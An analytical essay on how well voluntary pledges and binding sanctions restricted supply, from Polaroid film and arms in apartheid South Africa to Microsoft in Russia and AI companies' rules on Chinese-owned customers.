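Polaroid's ID-2 photographed a person and a sheet of personal details together and sealed both into a plastic card. According to *Polaroid in Südafrika* (Jelonnek 2019), 65 of the machines went to South Africa, 13 of them to the military. Campaigners seem to have been wrong that the ID-2 took pass photographs, but they were right that some were on Polaroid film. Jelonnek could not find a pass book in the ID-2's format, and a group of Polaroid employees insisted in 1971 that the machine had never produced a pass photograph. The same employees admitted that about 10 per cent of pass photographs were on Polaroid film, taken with other cameras. The Harvard Crimson's *100 Demonstrate Against Polaroid*, citing company statistics, put the share at 20 per cent for 1970.

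### The 1971 undertaking

Polaroid explained itself in full-page newspaper advertisements. In the first, in November 1970, it declared "We abhor apartheid" and pointed out that it had no factory in South Africa and earned little there. In the second, on 13 January 1971, after a company delegation had visited South Africa, it announced an "experiment". Polaroid would stop selling to the government, including the army and the police, but would keep supplying private customers. Its distributor, the independent South African company Frank and Hirsch, would pay its black employees more and train them for better jobs. Polaroid would also contribute to black education.

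Polaroid argued it could do more for black South Africans by staying than by leaving. The workers' movement thought only withdrawal would weaken white rule, and Hunter made the case for a boycott to the United Nations. Polaroid fired both of the movement's founders, according to the African Activist Archive's *Polaroid Revolutionary Workers Movement*. A Boston community group gave South African liberation movements $10,000 that it had received from Polaroid.

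Polaroid did not sell directly to anyone in South Africa, so keeping the promise was up to its distributor, Frank and Hirsch. No outsider had the job of checking the distributor's sales. Thomas Wyman, a senior vice-president at Polaroid, conceded to a US House subcommittee in 1971 that film could reach the South African government indirectly even if direct sales stopped.

### The delivery note

A delivery note of 22 September 1975 listed two kinds of Polaroid film for the Bantu Reference Bureau in Pretoria, which administered the pass books. Indrus Naidoo, who had worked for Frank and Hirsch, had a photocopy sent to the United States that October, according to the anti-apartheid magazine Southern Africa (1978).

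The story became public two years later. Naidoo's information went first to the American Committee on Africa, a campaign group, and then to Robert Lenzner of the *Boston Globe*, who publicised it in November 1977. Investigators Polaroid sent to South Africa found that Frank and Hirsch had hidden its sales to the government by billing through a Johannesburg drugstore and delivering the film in unmarked cartons and vehicles. On 21 November Polaroid cut its business ties with the country. The company's management denied having known about the sales, according to GBH's *Robert Lenzner uncovers the Polaroid scandal in South Africa*.

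By then little remained of the experiment. The Black Consciousness leader Steve Biko had died in police custody that September, and the government had since banned the association through which Polaroid supported black education. Withdrawal also cost Polaroid little, less than $5 million a year in lost sales.

Polaroid's pledge failed because a third party could resell the film and nobody independent was monitoring sales. AI companies whose customers resell access have the same weakness. An ordinary audit might not have caught the sales, since the invoices named a drugstore and an auditor would have had to trace the cartons as well as the payments. The scheme came to light through a leaked document, and Polaroid then acted quickly because the news threatened its reputation at home. A pledge that depends on leaks for enforcement can go unkept for years, as this one did.

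The withdrawal probably did not make pass books harder to produce. By Polaroid's own figures, at least four-fifths of pass photographs had not used its film. Polaroid did not tell its distributors in other countries to refuse South African orders. Its bigger rival, Kodak, kept selling in South Africa until it announced its departure in November 1986 (Los Angeles Times' *Kodak to Leave S. Africa, Stop Selling Products There*), a few months after the government abolished the pass laws.

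The campaign had more effect as pressure on other companies. *The World Is Watching* (2006) argues that Polaroid's experiment led other American companies to question their presence in South Africa. It also credits the experiment with inspiring student campaigns for divestment and the Sullivan Principles, a 1977 code under which American companies promised to treat their South African workers as they would workers at home.

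### The voluntary arms embargo

Arms should have been easier to withhold than film, because fewer countries could supply modern weapons and governments already licensed their export. In August 1963 the United Nations Security Council passed Resolution 181, which called on states to stop selling arms to South Africa. Each government interpreted this request for itself. The United States had already decided to withhold equipment for police or infantry work but to consider equipment for defence against the Soviet bloc. On that basis it refused South Africa parachutes and offered it Sidewinder air-to-air missiles, according to *History and the Technopolitics of Identity* (Edwards and Hecht, 2010).

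Aircraft were the largest loophole. *United States Restrictions on Exports to South Africa* (1979) reports that American aircraft sales to the country averaged $30 million a year in the late 1960s. After the Nixon administration relaxed its guidelines, the average rose to more than $170 million a year in 1974–76. Washington approved the sale of 25 civilian versions of the Huey, the helicopter American forces had flown in Vietnam, and six civilian versions of the C-130 military transport. In the first half of 1977, after Jimmy Carter became president, aircraft sales were only $13 million.

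The fall is too large to dismiss, although six months is a short period and aircraft orders are irregular. It came before the embargo became mandatory. Carter's officials had the same licensing powers as Nixon's but used them more strictly.

US law also bound American companies, whatever the status of the UN resolution. Between 1971 and 1975 the gun makers Colt and Winchester shipped small arms and ammunition to South Africa through third countries, and the US government successfully prosecuted both.

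### Resolution 418

African states wanted much broader sanctions in 1977, but the United States, Britain and France vetoed them. The Western members of the Security Council proposed an arms embargo instead, which the Council adopted on 4 November as Resolution 418. It ordered all states to stop supplying South Africa with "arms and related matériel of all types" and forbade any help with nuclear weapons. However, it only called on governments to review existing manufacturing licences with a view to ending them.

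The clearest change was in France, which had been one of South Africa's main suppliers. France had announced some limits of its own, but under the voluntary embargo it had gone on building two submarines and two corvettes for the South African navy. It cancelled their delivery and later sold them to Pakistan and Argentina.

The resolution did not define "related matériel", and the State Department told its embassies in Africa to "avoid interpreting" the text. Three weeks after voting for the embargo, the US government approved the sale of six Cessna light aircraft to private distributors in South Africa for crop-dusting. The South African air force already used Cessnas to watch the border, and some private owners flew their own planes in a volunteer force that the South African government paid and could call out. Britain's controls had similar gaps, which a report in the Anti-Apartheid Movement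 Archives lists as spare parts, manufacture under licence, "dual-purpose" equipment and supplies through third countries.

Some suppliers broke the rules. Space Research Corporation, an artillery company with premises on both sides of the Vermont-Quebec border, sent South Africa tens of thousands of shells in the late 1970s, along with technology for a long-range howitzer. Its founder, Gerald Bull, pleaded guilty in 1980 and went to prison, but South Africa already had the howitzer design.

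Israel was probably the most important remaining supplier. The Harvard Crimson's *Close Ties* (1983), a partisan article in a student newspaper, lists missile boats, howitzers, anti-tank missiles and radar among Israel's sales and licences. It also reports that South Africa bought 35 per cent of the naval ships Israel exported in the 1970s. That figure may be unreliable, but the naval trade is well established.

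### Making weapons at home

South Africa had begun to build its own arms industry after 1963. The state company Armscor and its subsidiaries made artillery, explosives and aircraft, while private companies built armoured vehicles and naval craft. By the 1980s the country could equip its own army and was exporting weapons.

Much of this production relied on foreign designs. South Africa assembled French Mirage fighters and built Israeli missile boats under licence, and its best howitzer came from Space Research Corporation. A licence granted before 1977 was more useful than a shipment, because the factory could keep producing after the supplier left.

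Combat aircraft were the hardest imports to replace. South Africa could not buy a new generation of fighters and did not manage to develop one, so it rebuilt its old Mirages with Israeli help. By 1988 its pilots faced newer Soviet-built MiG-23s over southern Angola. The embargo left the air force behind its opponents but caused the army much less difficulty.

South Africa managed to replace foreign nuclear technology completely. In 1975 members of the African National Congress took files from the South African embassy in Bonn that documented talks between a West German company, STEAG, and South Africa's uranium enrichment corporation. The ANC published its accusations, and STEAG withdrew the next year, citing financial reasons. The exposure ended STEAG's contract, much as Naidoo's photocopy ended Polaroid's sales, but South Africa already had what it needed. It went on with a similar process,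 which it insisted was its own, and eventually built six atomic bombs.

### The American computer controls of 1978

South Africa made almost no computers, so a few foreign companies could in principle have cut off its supply. A 1975 magazine survey counted 1,119 machines in the country. They were large, expensive and easy to trace. IBM had nearly half the market, and Britain's ICL was another leading supplier. The pass system's register of the black population ran on an ICL machine. IBM failed to win that contract but built the equivalent register for everyone else.

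Carter's administration treated computers as "related matériel". A presidential directive of 28 November 1977 prohibited sales to the South African police and military, and the Commerce Department put it into regulations the following February. The rules covered all goods. A company could not export or re-export an item if it knew, or had "reason to know", that the police or military would use it or that it would be used to service their equipment. It also could not let American parts go into foreign-made products for them. Existing servicing contracts could run for two more months, according to a U.S. State Department record of the discussions. In September 1978 the Commerce Department clarified that the prison service and highway patrolmen counted as police. The National Institute of Defence Research did not count, unless the exporter knew or had reason to know that the work was for the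 military or police.

This rule was binding, but it depended on what the exporter knew, and South Africa could keep exporters from knowing much. The State Tender Board bought for several departments at once, which hid the final user. South African law allowed the state to seize privately owned goods for security purposes and punished anyone who revealed security information. The Commerce Department could have barred South African buyers who broke the conditions from receiving more American goods, but it seems to have done so rarely, if ever.

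### How the computer makers responded

IBM and other American companies said they had stopped selling directly to the military. Yet a South African industry analyst estimated that subsidiaries outside the United States made more than 70 per cent of the American computer equipment sold in South Africa. In August 1979 a US embassy official cabled Washington that most American companies had managed to "continue sales by shifting to non-U.S. sources for components". *U.S. Data Processing Corporations Are Supplying South Africa with the Brains* (Conrad, 1982), by a researcher for a Quaker campaign group, quotes the cable. American companies still had 75 per cent of South African computer sales in 1980.

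At least one consignment of restricted equipment reached the police through Britain. In 1978 nine disc storage units made by Control Data, an American company, arrived as part of a system that ICL had assembled there. Control Data denied responsibility, and the US Commerce Department investigated. ICL faced no such investigation at home, because Britain treated computers as normal trade even when the buyers were the police or the military. About 2,000 ICL workers in Britain went on strike in 1978 over the company's sales to the South African police.

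Conrad also suggested that IBM had supplied the police with software, citing a South African catalogue that listed an IBM "Law Enforcement System". Edwards and Hecht consider this improbable, since the police mainly used ICL machines, which could hardly have run IBM programs. They also doubt campaigners' claims that officers could call up pass records instantly. From interviews with former officials and industry employees, they conclude that the population registers mostly helped clerks to enter and correct records. The police had their great early success with computers in recovering stolen cars, and for political intelligence they probably relied more on informers and torture than on computers. These conclusions are tentative because the police destroyed most of their files around 1992. If the conclusions are right, a complete cut-off would have disrupted the administration of apartheid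 more than its policing.

The Reagan administration then loosened the American rules. From March 1982 it generally allowed foreign-made systems for the security forces to contain up to 20 per cent American components. It had already approved the sale of a Univac computer to Atlas Aircraft, an Armscor subsidiary. In 1983 it limited the computer ban to five named "apartheid-enforcing agencies", and buyers could then order through any agency not on the list. Congress tightened the restrictions again with the Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act of 1986.

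IBM announced that October that it would sell its South African subsidiary to local employees. Jack Clarke, who ran the subsidiary, later said that senior managers no longer wanted to spend so much time defending it to Congress and the public. Shareholder activists had raised the issue at every annual meeting since 1972. The business was easy to give up, since it brought in less than 1 per cent of IBM's revenue, by the company's own account. Edwards and Hecht regard the departure of IBM and most other American computer companies as a success for the anti-apartheid movement. The pressure did succeed in getting the companies to leave, but IBM's machines were still for sale in South Africa. Kodak, which left a month later, was the first departing company to also withdraw its products from the South African market, according to the Los Angeles Times.

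### Law, disclosure and the number of suppliers

Legally binding restrictions worked best where a single government controlled the supply. France could stop the submarines and corvettes because French yards were building them and the ships needed official permission to leave. The mandatory resolution was probably the main reason for that decision, since the voluntary one had not produced it in 14 years. But in the United States, aircraft sales rose for years and then collapsed under the same licensing law, so most of the fall came from a change of government.

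American and British companies held most of the computer market, and South Africa had no computer industry of its own. A joint rule that also covered the companies' foreign subsidiaries could have cut off most of the supply for years. But Britain had no rule, and the American one mainly changed where companies made the machines. Better monitoring alone would not have solved this, because the US government had known about the shift in production since 1979 and relaxed the controls anyway.

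Polaroid withdrew because of the leaked document and the publicity, not because of any law. The pass office could manage without Polaroid film because there were many other suppliers. The 1978 American regulations would probably not have stopped Polaroid's sales to the office, since they covered the police and the military, and the Bantu Reference Bureau belonged to neither. Polaroid had promised not to sell to any part of the government, which the regulations never required.

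## Software and cloud companies in Russia after 2022

Within weeks of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, more than 1,000 international companies announced they would leave Russia or cut back their business there. Most were not legally required to. Technology companies were the most prominent group to go, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Once bitten, twice shy* (2025). One of them, Microsoft, promised to stop new sales but kept serving existing customers. Two years later the European Union (EU) banned part of that remaining trade, so Microsoft's conduct under a promise can be compared with its conduct under a law.

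### How many companies left

The best-known low estimate comes from Evenett and Pisani (2023), two professors in Switzerland. In *Less than Nine Percent of Western Firms Have Divested from Russia*, they used Orbis, a database of company ownership, to find companies with Russian subsidiaries from the EU and the G7, a group of large, rich democracies. They found 1,404 companies with 2,405 subsidiaries, according to the University of St.Gallen (2023), and then looked for confirmation that the owners had disposed of them. By the end of November 2022, 120 companies, or 8.5 per cent, had divested at least one subsidiary.

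The two researchers did not count suspensions or announcements. *A reality check on divestment from Russia*, in IPS Journal, explains that companies might break many such promises, and that a company that suspends operations still has taxes to pay and staff under contract. The researchers considered any estimate between 5 and 13 per cent defensible.

A team at the Yale School of Management, led by Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, had been publishing a much longer list since the first days of the war. The team graded companies from A (withdrawal) to F ("digging in") based on their public statements. Companies without a Russian subsidiary could also appear. United Airlines was on the list because it had stopped flying through Russian airspace, and it lost several routes to India as a result.

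The Yale team joined researchers at the Kyiv School of Economics (KSE) to defend their lists. In *The Russian Business Retreat*, Sonnenfeld, Mylovanov and colleagues (2023) accused the Swiss researchers of using fabricated data. They pointed out that the Swiss list included Yandex, often called Russia's Google, and hundreds of individuals, some of them Russian oligarchs. The Swiss researchers replied with lawyers' letters, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Two scientific groups clash over methodology behind exodus of Western companies* (2023).

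The Yale team had a point about Yandex, which is not normally considered a Western company. But even if half the entries on the Swiss list were wrong and all 120 exits were genuine, only about 17 per cent of the remaining companies would have divested. Most of the disagreement comes from what each side counted.

The share of foreign companies that have left Russia depends on which companies are counted. KSE Institute counts a company as having exited only once it has sold or liquidated its Russian business. Its *80th issue of the regular digest on impact of foreign companies' exit* (2026) lists 565 exits among about 4,300 entries in July 2026, or 13.1 per cent. The entries include sports bodies, films and firms that only traded with Russia and had nothing there to sell. The institute prefers the 1,646 corporate groups with known Russian revenue, of which about 34 per cent have exited. An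 audit by the consulting firm Kept, limited to about 300 large companies from states that Moscow calls "unfriendly", found that 62 per cent had left by the end of 2024, according to The Kyiv Independent's *62% of foreign companies from 'unfriendly' states exit Russia amid war*.

| Count | Companies included | What counted as leaving | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenett and Pisani, November 2022 | 1,404 EU and G7 owners of Russian subsidiaries | Completed divestment of at least one subsidiary | 8.5% |
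| Yale, early 2023 | Mainly multinationals with revenue above $100 million | Public statement of a cutback, suspension or exit | Over 1,000 companies |
| KSE Institute, July 2026 | About 4,300 entries of all kinds | Completed sale or liquidation | 13.1% |
| KSE Institute, July 2026 | 1,646 groups with known Russian revenue | Completed sale or liquidation | About 34% |
| Kept, end of 2024 | About 300 large firms from "unfriendly" states | Full withdrawal | 62% |

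Larger companies were evidently more likely to leave. The 565 departed companies that KSE counted employed 42.8 per cent of foreign companies' staff in Russia in 2021. The proportions leaving and staying have hardly changed since the autumn of 2022, and only 18 companies completed an exit in the first half of 2026.

These percentages don't measure how often companies broke promises, because most of the companies that stayed had never promised to leave. KSE lists another 1,373 that announced a departure or a suspension but have not completed an exit, and those that promised only to suspend business may have kept their word. Others needed permission to sell. Under an October 2022 decree, 45 foreign banks could sell their Russian assets only with Putin's personal approval, according to IPS Journal. Citigroup did not complete the sale of its Russian bank until 2026.

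Sonnenfeld and colleagues concluded in 2023 that virtually every company that had announced an exit was following through. They were defending their own list, but they did give lower grades to companies that made no progress. International Paper said in March 2022 that it would "explore strategic options" for its half of a Russian pulp business. The Yale and KSE teams kept the company in their lowest category until it arranged a sale in January 2023.

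Leaving Russia often cost companies little. Evenett and Pisani found that the companies that left tended to be less profitable than those that stayed, and the Yale team found that share prices did better in the first month of the war for companies that withdrew more fully. Some exits were expensive, though. The oil company BP wrote off $24.4 billion after deciding to give up its stake in Russia's Rosneft.

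### Microsoft's promise

On 4 March 2022 Microsoft condemned the invasion of Ukraine and announced that it would "suspend all new sales of Microsoft products and services in Russia". It said it was also stopping many parts of its Russian business to comply with sanctions. Its withdrawal was therefore only partly voluntary, but suspending all new sales went further than the law then required.

Microsoft's March 2022 promise covered only new sales. In June 2022 the company cut back its Russian operations, affecting more than 400 employees, but said it would continue to meet its existing contracts, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft scales down Russia operations which may affect more than 400 employees* (2022). It did not announce that it would stop renewing Russian companies' licences until August 2023, 17 months after the promise, as The Record's *Russians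 will no longer be able to access Microsoft cloud services* reports. Existing subscriptions continued.

Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services, also stopped accepting new customers from Russia and Belarus in March 2022 but kept its existing ones. According to the head of a Russian computer manufacturers' association, the American software company Oracle left more abruptly and withdrew prepaid licences, and lawsuits followed between distributors, integrators and end customers. Microsoft therefore had good commercial reasons to honour its contracts, and it appears to have kept its promise. But the promise allowed a Russian factory that was already a customer to keep using the software for two more years.

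### The EU ban

The EU closed most of that gap on 18 December 2023 with *Council Regulation (EU) 2023/2878*, part of its twelfth package of sanctions. The regulation prohibits supplying software, directly or indirectly, to the Russian government or any organisation established in Russia if the software is for managing enterprises or for design and manufacturing. Enterprise software includes tools for accounting, business intelligence (analysing company data), customer records and project management. Design and manufacturing software includes computer-aided design. Suppliers had until 20 March 2024 to wind up older contracts.

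The ban also covers cloud downloads and software updates, according to the European Commission's *Software* (2024), a set of questions and answers for companies. The commission said the ban was meant to hamper Russia's industrial capacity and deprive the buyers of the latest software. That makes it a denial sanction, whereas Microsoft's promise was mainly meant to condemn the war and support Ukraine.

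American companies have to obey the EU's software restrictions because the 2014 regulation they amended applies to any business done wholly or partly in the EU, as well as to EU citizens and companies anywhere. Private individuals in Russia can still buy the software, and there is an exception for public health emergencies and natural disasters. Russian subsidiaries of companies from the EU and its partner countries were automatically exempt until 20 June 2024 and have needed an authorisation since. National authorities can also approve supplies for certain other purposes, including civil nuclear power and Russians' contributions to international open-source projects.

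Each EU member state sets its own penalties for breaching sanctions. In April 2024 the EU adopted a directive that requires member states to make serious breaches a crime, with maximum fines for companies of at least 5 per cent of worldwide turnover or €40 million. Member states had until May 2025 to change their laws, so the penalties Microsoft could face in the spring of 2024 depended on the country.

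### The cut-off of 2024

In a letter published by BleepingComputer (2024), Microsoft told its Russian corporate customers that it "must terminate these subscriptions by March 20, 2024" unless EU regulators gave new guidance or an authorisation. After talks with Softline, a large Russian distributor, Microsoft reportedly agreed to wait until the end of the month.

Microsoft began disconnecting its cloud products in Russia on the evening of 16 May, eight weeks after the legal deadline. Interfax's *Microsoft starts rolling disconnection of its cloud products in Russia* (2024) reports, citing Softline, that Microsoft was disconnecting customers in batches of five to ten. The reason for the delay is unclear. National authorities could have authorised some of the supplies, but Microsoft did not answer The Record's question about the earlier postponement.

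The list of products is also uncertain, since Microsoft's letter named none. The state news agency TASS compiled a list of more than 50, including the Azure cloud platform, Teams, SQL Server and Excel, and Softline published its own. Softline reported that the first disconnections affected Power BI, Visio and Project. Power BI is business intelligence software and Project is project management software, so both clearly fall within the EU's categories. It is harder to see why Excel or Teams would be cut off, unless Microsoft was being cautious. Softline also had a commercial interest in a long list because it was selling help with moving to Russian alternatives.

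Individual customers kept their access, according to The Moscow Times' *Microsoft Blocks Russian Corporate Clients From Cloud Services, Vendor Says* (2024).

The EU has since expanded the ban. In July 2025 it added banking and finance software, with a wind-down period to 30 September for older contracts, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). It added access to AI models and high-performance computing in October 2025 and cybersecurity services in April 2026, according to the European Commission's *EU adopts 20th package sanctions against Russia* (2026).

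### The American rule

The United States acted after the EU, although most of the companies concerned were American. On 12 June 2024 the US Treasury's sanctions office, the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), issued a determination that took effect on 12 September. By then Microsoft had been disconnecting customers for almost four months.

OFAC's *Publication of Russian Harmful Foreign Activities Sanctions Regulations Determination* (2024) bars American people and companies, wherever located, from providing anyone in Russia with information technology consultancy or design services, or with support or cloud services for enterprise management software or for design and manufacturing software. Unlike the EU's rule, it covers individuals as well as organisations. According to OFAC's *FAQ 1184*, the aim was to disrupt the Russian defence industry's reliance on Western technology.

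OFAC excluded services to Russian entities that Americans own or control, services for winding down a business that Russians do not own, and services for software that the Commerce Department allows companies to export to Russia. Separate general licences issued the same day authorised some transactions involving agricultural and medical goods, according to The National Law Review's *OFAC Tightens Russia Sanctions; BIS Cracks Down on Diversion* (2024).

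The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the statute behind the rule, sets the penalties. A wilful breach can bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. OFAC can also impose a civil penalty without proving intent. In 2024 the maximum was about $368,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater.

### How Russian customers responded

Up to 90 per cent of corporate and state customers in Russia had used Microsoft products, according to The Record, and many were slow to replace them after 2022. Changing supplier could mean rebuilding an entire computer system, and even file formats and fonts differed. Big Russian banks asked the government for time until 2027 because no domestic product matched those of Oracle and the German company SAP. Alexey Smirnov, whose company makes the competing Russian operating system Alt, called it short-sighted to have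 stored data with Microsoft.

Softline steered customers towards Russian services such as Yandex 360, but other organisations kept using foreign products. BleepingComputer reports that many had already bought Microsoft subscriptions through foreign accounts. The Record reports that state agencies and large corporations were reportedly buying banned technology through intermediaries abroad. Resellers in Asia and Turkey were still supplying Russia with networking equipment from Cisco, an American company that had left the country.

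There are no reliable figures for how many companies did this or how many turned to unlicensed copies. Copying is useful only for programs that customers can run on their own machines, although Softline warned that the on-site version of SQL Server would no longer get security updates. Microsoft can cut off a service that runs on its own computers by closing the customer's account, if it knows whose account it is.

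### From promise to ban

The ban forced Microsoft to cut off existing customers, which it had chosen not to do for two years. Softline could negotiate only the date of the cutoff. The ban also applied to Microsoft's rivals, so no EU supplier could lawfully take over the business Microsoft was giving up. Amazon sent its Russian customers a similar warning in March 2024. Under its promise alone, Microsoft could have resumed sales at any time, with some damage to its reputation.

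In other ways, Microsoft's promise was stricter than the EU's rules. It covered new sales of every product to every customer in Russia, while the EU listed only particular kinds of software and did not cover sales to individuals. Microsoft's own policy therefore still governed new subscriptions for home use.

Neither measure did much about customers who bought through another country. The European Commission told suppliers that they could keep serving multinational clients with Russian affiliates, and that the ban did not affect sales to entities in other countries. The exception was suspected circumvention, such as a client wanting the software mainly for use in Russia. Suppliers had to check for this, but a company registered in Turkey has little reason to tell Microsoft that its users are in Moscow. Polaroid had the same difficulty in the 1970s, when its South African distributor hid sales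 to the government by billing them through a drugstore.

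## AI companies' own limits on who may use their models

AI providers give customers access to their AI models, usually over the internet. The models run on the provider's own computers or on those of a cloud company that resells them. Like Microsoft in Russia, either company can close an account but may not know who is behind it.

Providers use location rules, based on where a customer is, and ownership rules, based on who owns or controls it. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore passes a location rule that excludes China but fails an ownership rule that excludes Chinese-owned companies. Most of the arguments of 2026 were about subsidiaries like this.

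### What the law required and what companies chose

American sanctions forbid most trade with Iran and North Korea, so a provider that refuses customers there is only obeying the law. Refusals of Russian customers reflect both law and company choice. The EU extended its sanctions on Russia to cover access to AI models in October 2025, but Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, was already refusing companies based in Russia a month earlier, according to RTÉ's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities*.

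AI companies that refuse Chinese customers have mostly done so by choice. By July 2026 the US government had restricted access to a few of the newest models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and two of Anthropic's, but it had not banned the sale of AI to Chinese companies in general. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the June order that covered the Anthropic models. The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms* (2026) explains that American export controls name particular organisations and places, and that Singapore is not among them.

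The Chinese government already blocks ChatGPT and Claude, so American providers give up little by refusing ordinary Chinese consumers. The business they could lose is with companies and software developers. The table lists the main American sellers' policies towards that business, as the companies described them in 2025 and 2026 and, for Microsoft, as journalists reported them.

| Seller | Location rule | Ownership rule |
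|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Excludes mainland China | Excludes companies under Chinese control, wherever they operate |
| OpenAI | Blocks direct access from mainland China | No general rule; accepts some Chinese-owned companies abroad |
| Google | Offers its models in Singapore and Hong Kong but not in mainland China | None known |
| Microsoft, reselling OpenAI's models | Looser than OpenAI's own | None known against Chinese owners |

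### OpenAI's cut-off in China, 2024

OpenAI had never listed China as a supported country, but developers there could still reach its API, which lets customers' software send requests to its models. In June 2024 OpenAI notified them that it would start blocking their access the following month. It described this as "additional steps to block API traffic" from unsupported regions, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Reportedly Moving to Block Chinese Access to AI Tools*.

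No government on either side had forced OpenAI's decision, and GZERO Media judged it a precaution. Lin, a reporter for BTW, thought American pressure on Chinese AI companies and OpenAI's wish to focus on other markets might both have contributed.

Chinese companies immediately began courting the developers OpenAI had cut off in 2024. GZERO Media expected SenseTime, Baidu and Zhipu to benefit. Zhipu, now better known as Z.ai, listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and by June they had risen by more than 800 per cent, according to Fortune (2026). The cut-off gave Zhipu a chance to win over OpenAI's users, but it was probably a small cause of that rise among many.

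### Anthropic's ownership rule

On 4 September 2025 Anthropic became the first large American AI company to restrict access based on who owns the customer. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) explained that companies from excluded jurisdictions had kept using Claude through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. The new terms bar any organisation whose ownership puts it under the control of a jurisdiction where Anthropic does not offer its products, wherever the organisation operates. This includes entities "more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly" by companies headquartered in those jurisdictions.

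Suppose a Beijing company owns all of a Hong Kong holding company, which owns 60 per cent of a software firm in Singapore. Anthropic excludes the Singapore firm, even if it has never done business in mainland China. If the holding company owned 40 per cent, the firm would pass the percentage test, but Anthropic could still refuse it on the ground that Beijing controlled it in some other way. The test depends on where the owning company has its headquarters, so a firm whose Chinese founder holds the shares personally and runs it from Singapore would pass. Anthropic decides doubtful cases itself, and no outside body reviews its decisions.

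Anthropic's main reason was that Chinese law can compel companies to share data and help the intelligence services. It also feared distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, and it did not want excluded companies to use Claude to compete with American and allied technology companies. That last reason is partly commercial, since Anthropic is one of those companies. This probably makes the rule more durable, because dropping it would help Anthropic's rivals.

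RTÉ reported that an Anthropic executive had told the *Financial Times* the rule would reduce revenue by an amount in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars" and expected some of the business to go to competitors. The expected loss was far more than Polaroid had given up in South Africa, but Anthropic had raised $13 billion that week.

Nicholas Cook, a lawyer who had worked in China for 15 years, expected the immediate commercial effect there to be modest because many Chinese groups had already chosen locally developed AI. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea* also predicted that Chinese companies would keep using models such as Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi.

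### The Singapore sales

In July 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Google were supplying AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. Both suppliers confirmed it. The three parent companies are on the Pentagon's 1260H list of companies the US government accuses of links to the Chinese military, but the sales were legal because being on the list does not bar a company from buying American AI. Constantin (2026) called Singapore a "side door" in *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms*.

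OpenAI said it blocked direct access from mainland China but accepted some Chinese-owned companies in places where it could apply safeguards and watch for misuse. "We don't think nationality alone should decide access," it said. Google said its services were available in Singapore and Hong Kong under terms that prohibit distillation. It also conceded that geographical restrictions alone could not stop sophisticated users, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Google Confirm AI Model Sales To Singapore Units* (2026).

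Neither company had promised to refuse Chinese-owned customers abroad, so neither had broken a promise. The stronger criticism is that restricting access by location does little to keep advanced models from a company with offices in several countries. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, argued that companies based in China should not get the most advanced models, whichever country they connect from. In Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAI and Google are supplying AI to Chinese groups*, he describes export controls as the main tool for slowing China's progress.

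OpenAI's defence depends on how well it can monitor its customers. In June, it suspended API access for users affiliated with Alibaba over suspected distillation and reported the matter to the US government. According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI and Google sell AI models to blacklisted China groups*, it disclosed the suspension after the *Financial Times* contacted it. OpenAI's monitoring detected the suspected distillation, but by the time it suspended their access, the users had already received the model's answers, which OpenAI could not take back.

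### Anthropic's difficulty with enforcement

Anthropic's rule would have excluded all three Singapore subsidiaries. But in June 2026 Anthropic told Congress that it believed Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 28.8 million interactions with Claude. Alibaba did not comment. It was separately asking an American court to remove it from the 1260H list, calling its inclusion "arbitrary and capricious".

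If the accusation is right, Alibaba used Anthropic's models heavily even though Anthropic banned it outright. OpenAI had no outright ban on Alibaba, but it closed Alibaba-linked accounts in the same month. Anthropic's stricter rule meant Alibaba had to use deception to get access, which gave Anthropic a clear reason to close the accounts and evidence to show Congress.

The *Financial Times* also found that other Chinese companies, including the payments group Ant and TikTok's owner ByteDance, were still using Claude through foreign subsidiaries, cloud services and employees' personal accounts. These practices breached Anthropic's terms but apparently no American or Chinese law, *Free Press Journal* reported. The usual penalty for a customer that breaks the rule is therefore the loss of its account.

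Anthropic acknowledged that its restrictions were hard to enforce and announced new measures to close some of the gaps. It reportedly began asking users with suspicious accounts for identity documents. It also said it was the only frontier AI company that restricts sales to Chinese-controlled companies, including their foreign subsidiaries.

Alibaba banned its employees from using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, after reports that it contained hidden code that could flag users in China or with links to a Chinese laboratory. The Decoder's *Claude Code's complicated China problem* quotes an Anthropic employee, Thariq Shihipar, who described the code as a March experiment against account abuse and distillation and said stronger safeguards had since replaced it. Alibaba's ban may have reduced its employees' use of Claude more than Anthropic's terms had.

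### After July 2026

Neither OpenAI nor Google appears to have adopted a general ownership rule against Chinese companies after the July reports. The dispute shifted to Microsoft, which has the right to resell OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service. ByteDance had generally been Microsoft's biggest AI customer in recent years and was on track to spend more than $1 billion a year on Microsoft's AI and cloud services, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Makes Big AI Inroads in China by Selling OpenAI Models* (2026). Ant, Meituan and Tencent were also customers.

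The Information's *Microsoft Nears $500 Million Deal to Sell AI to ByteDance, Irking OpenAI* reported that in November ByteDance was in advanced talks to spend roughly another $500 million, mainly on OpenAI's models. OpenAI had been complaining to Microsoft that Chinese companies were distilling its models. *ByteDance nears $500m Azure deal for OpenAI models, The Information reports* (2026) said that OpenAI blocks most Chinese companies but Microsoft does not apply the same restrictions. The report did not accuse ByteDance of distillation. The two sides had not yet concluded the deal on 19 November, when Lü (2026) wrote in the Chinese business outlet Yicai that Microsoft believed ByteDance used the models mainly for tasks such as software development.

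OpenAI may have become stricter between July, when it defended its sales to some Chinese-owned companies, and November, or both descriptions could fit the same policy. Either way, the model's maker and its reseller had different rules for the same customer. The reseller earns the cloud revenue, while distillation probably hurts the maker more.

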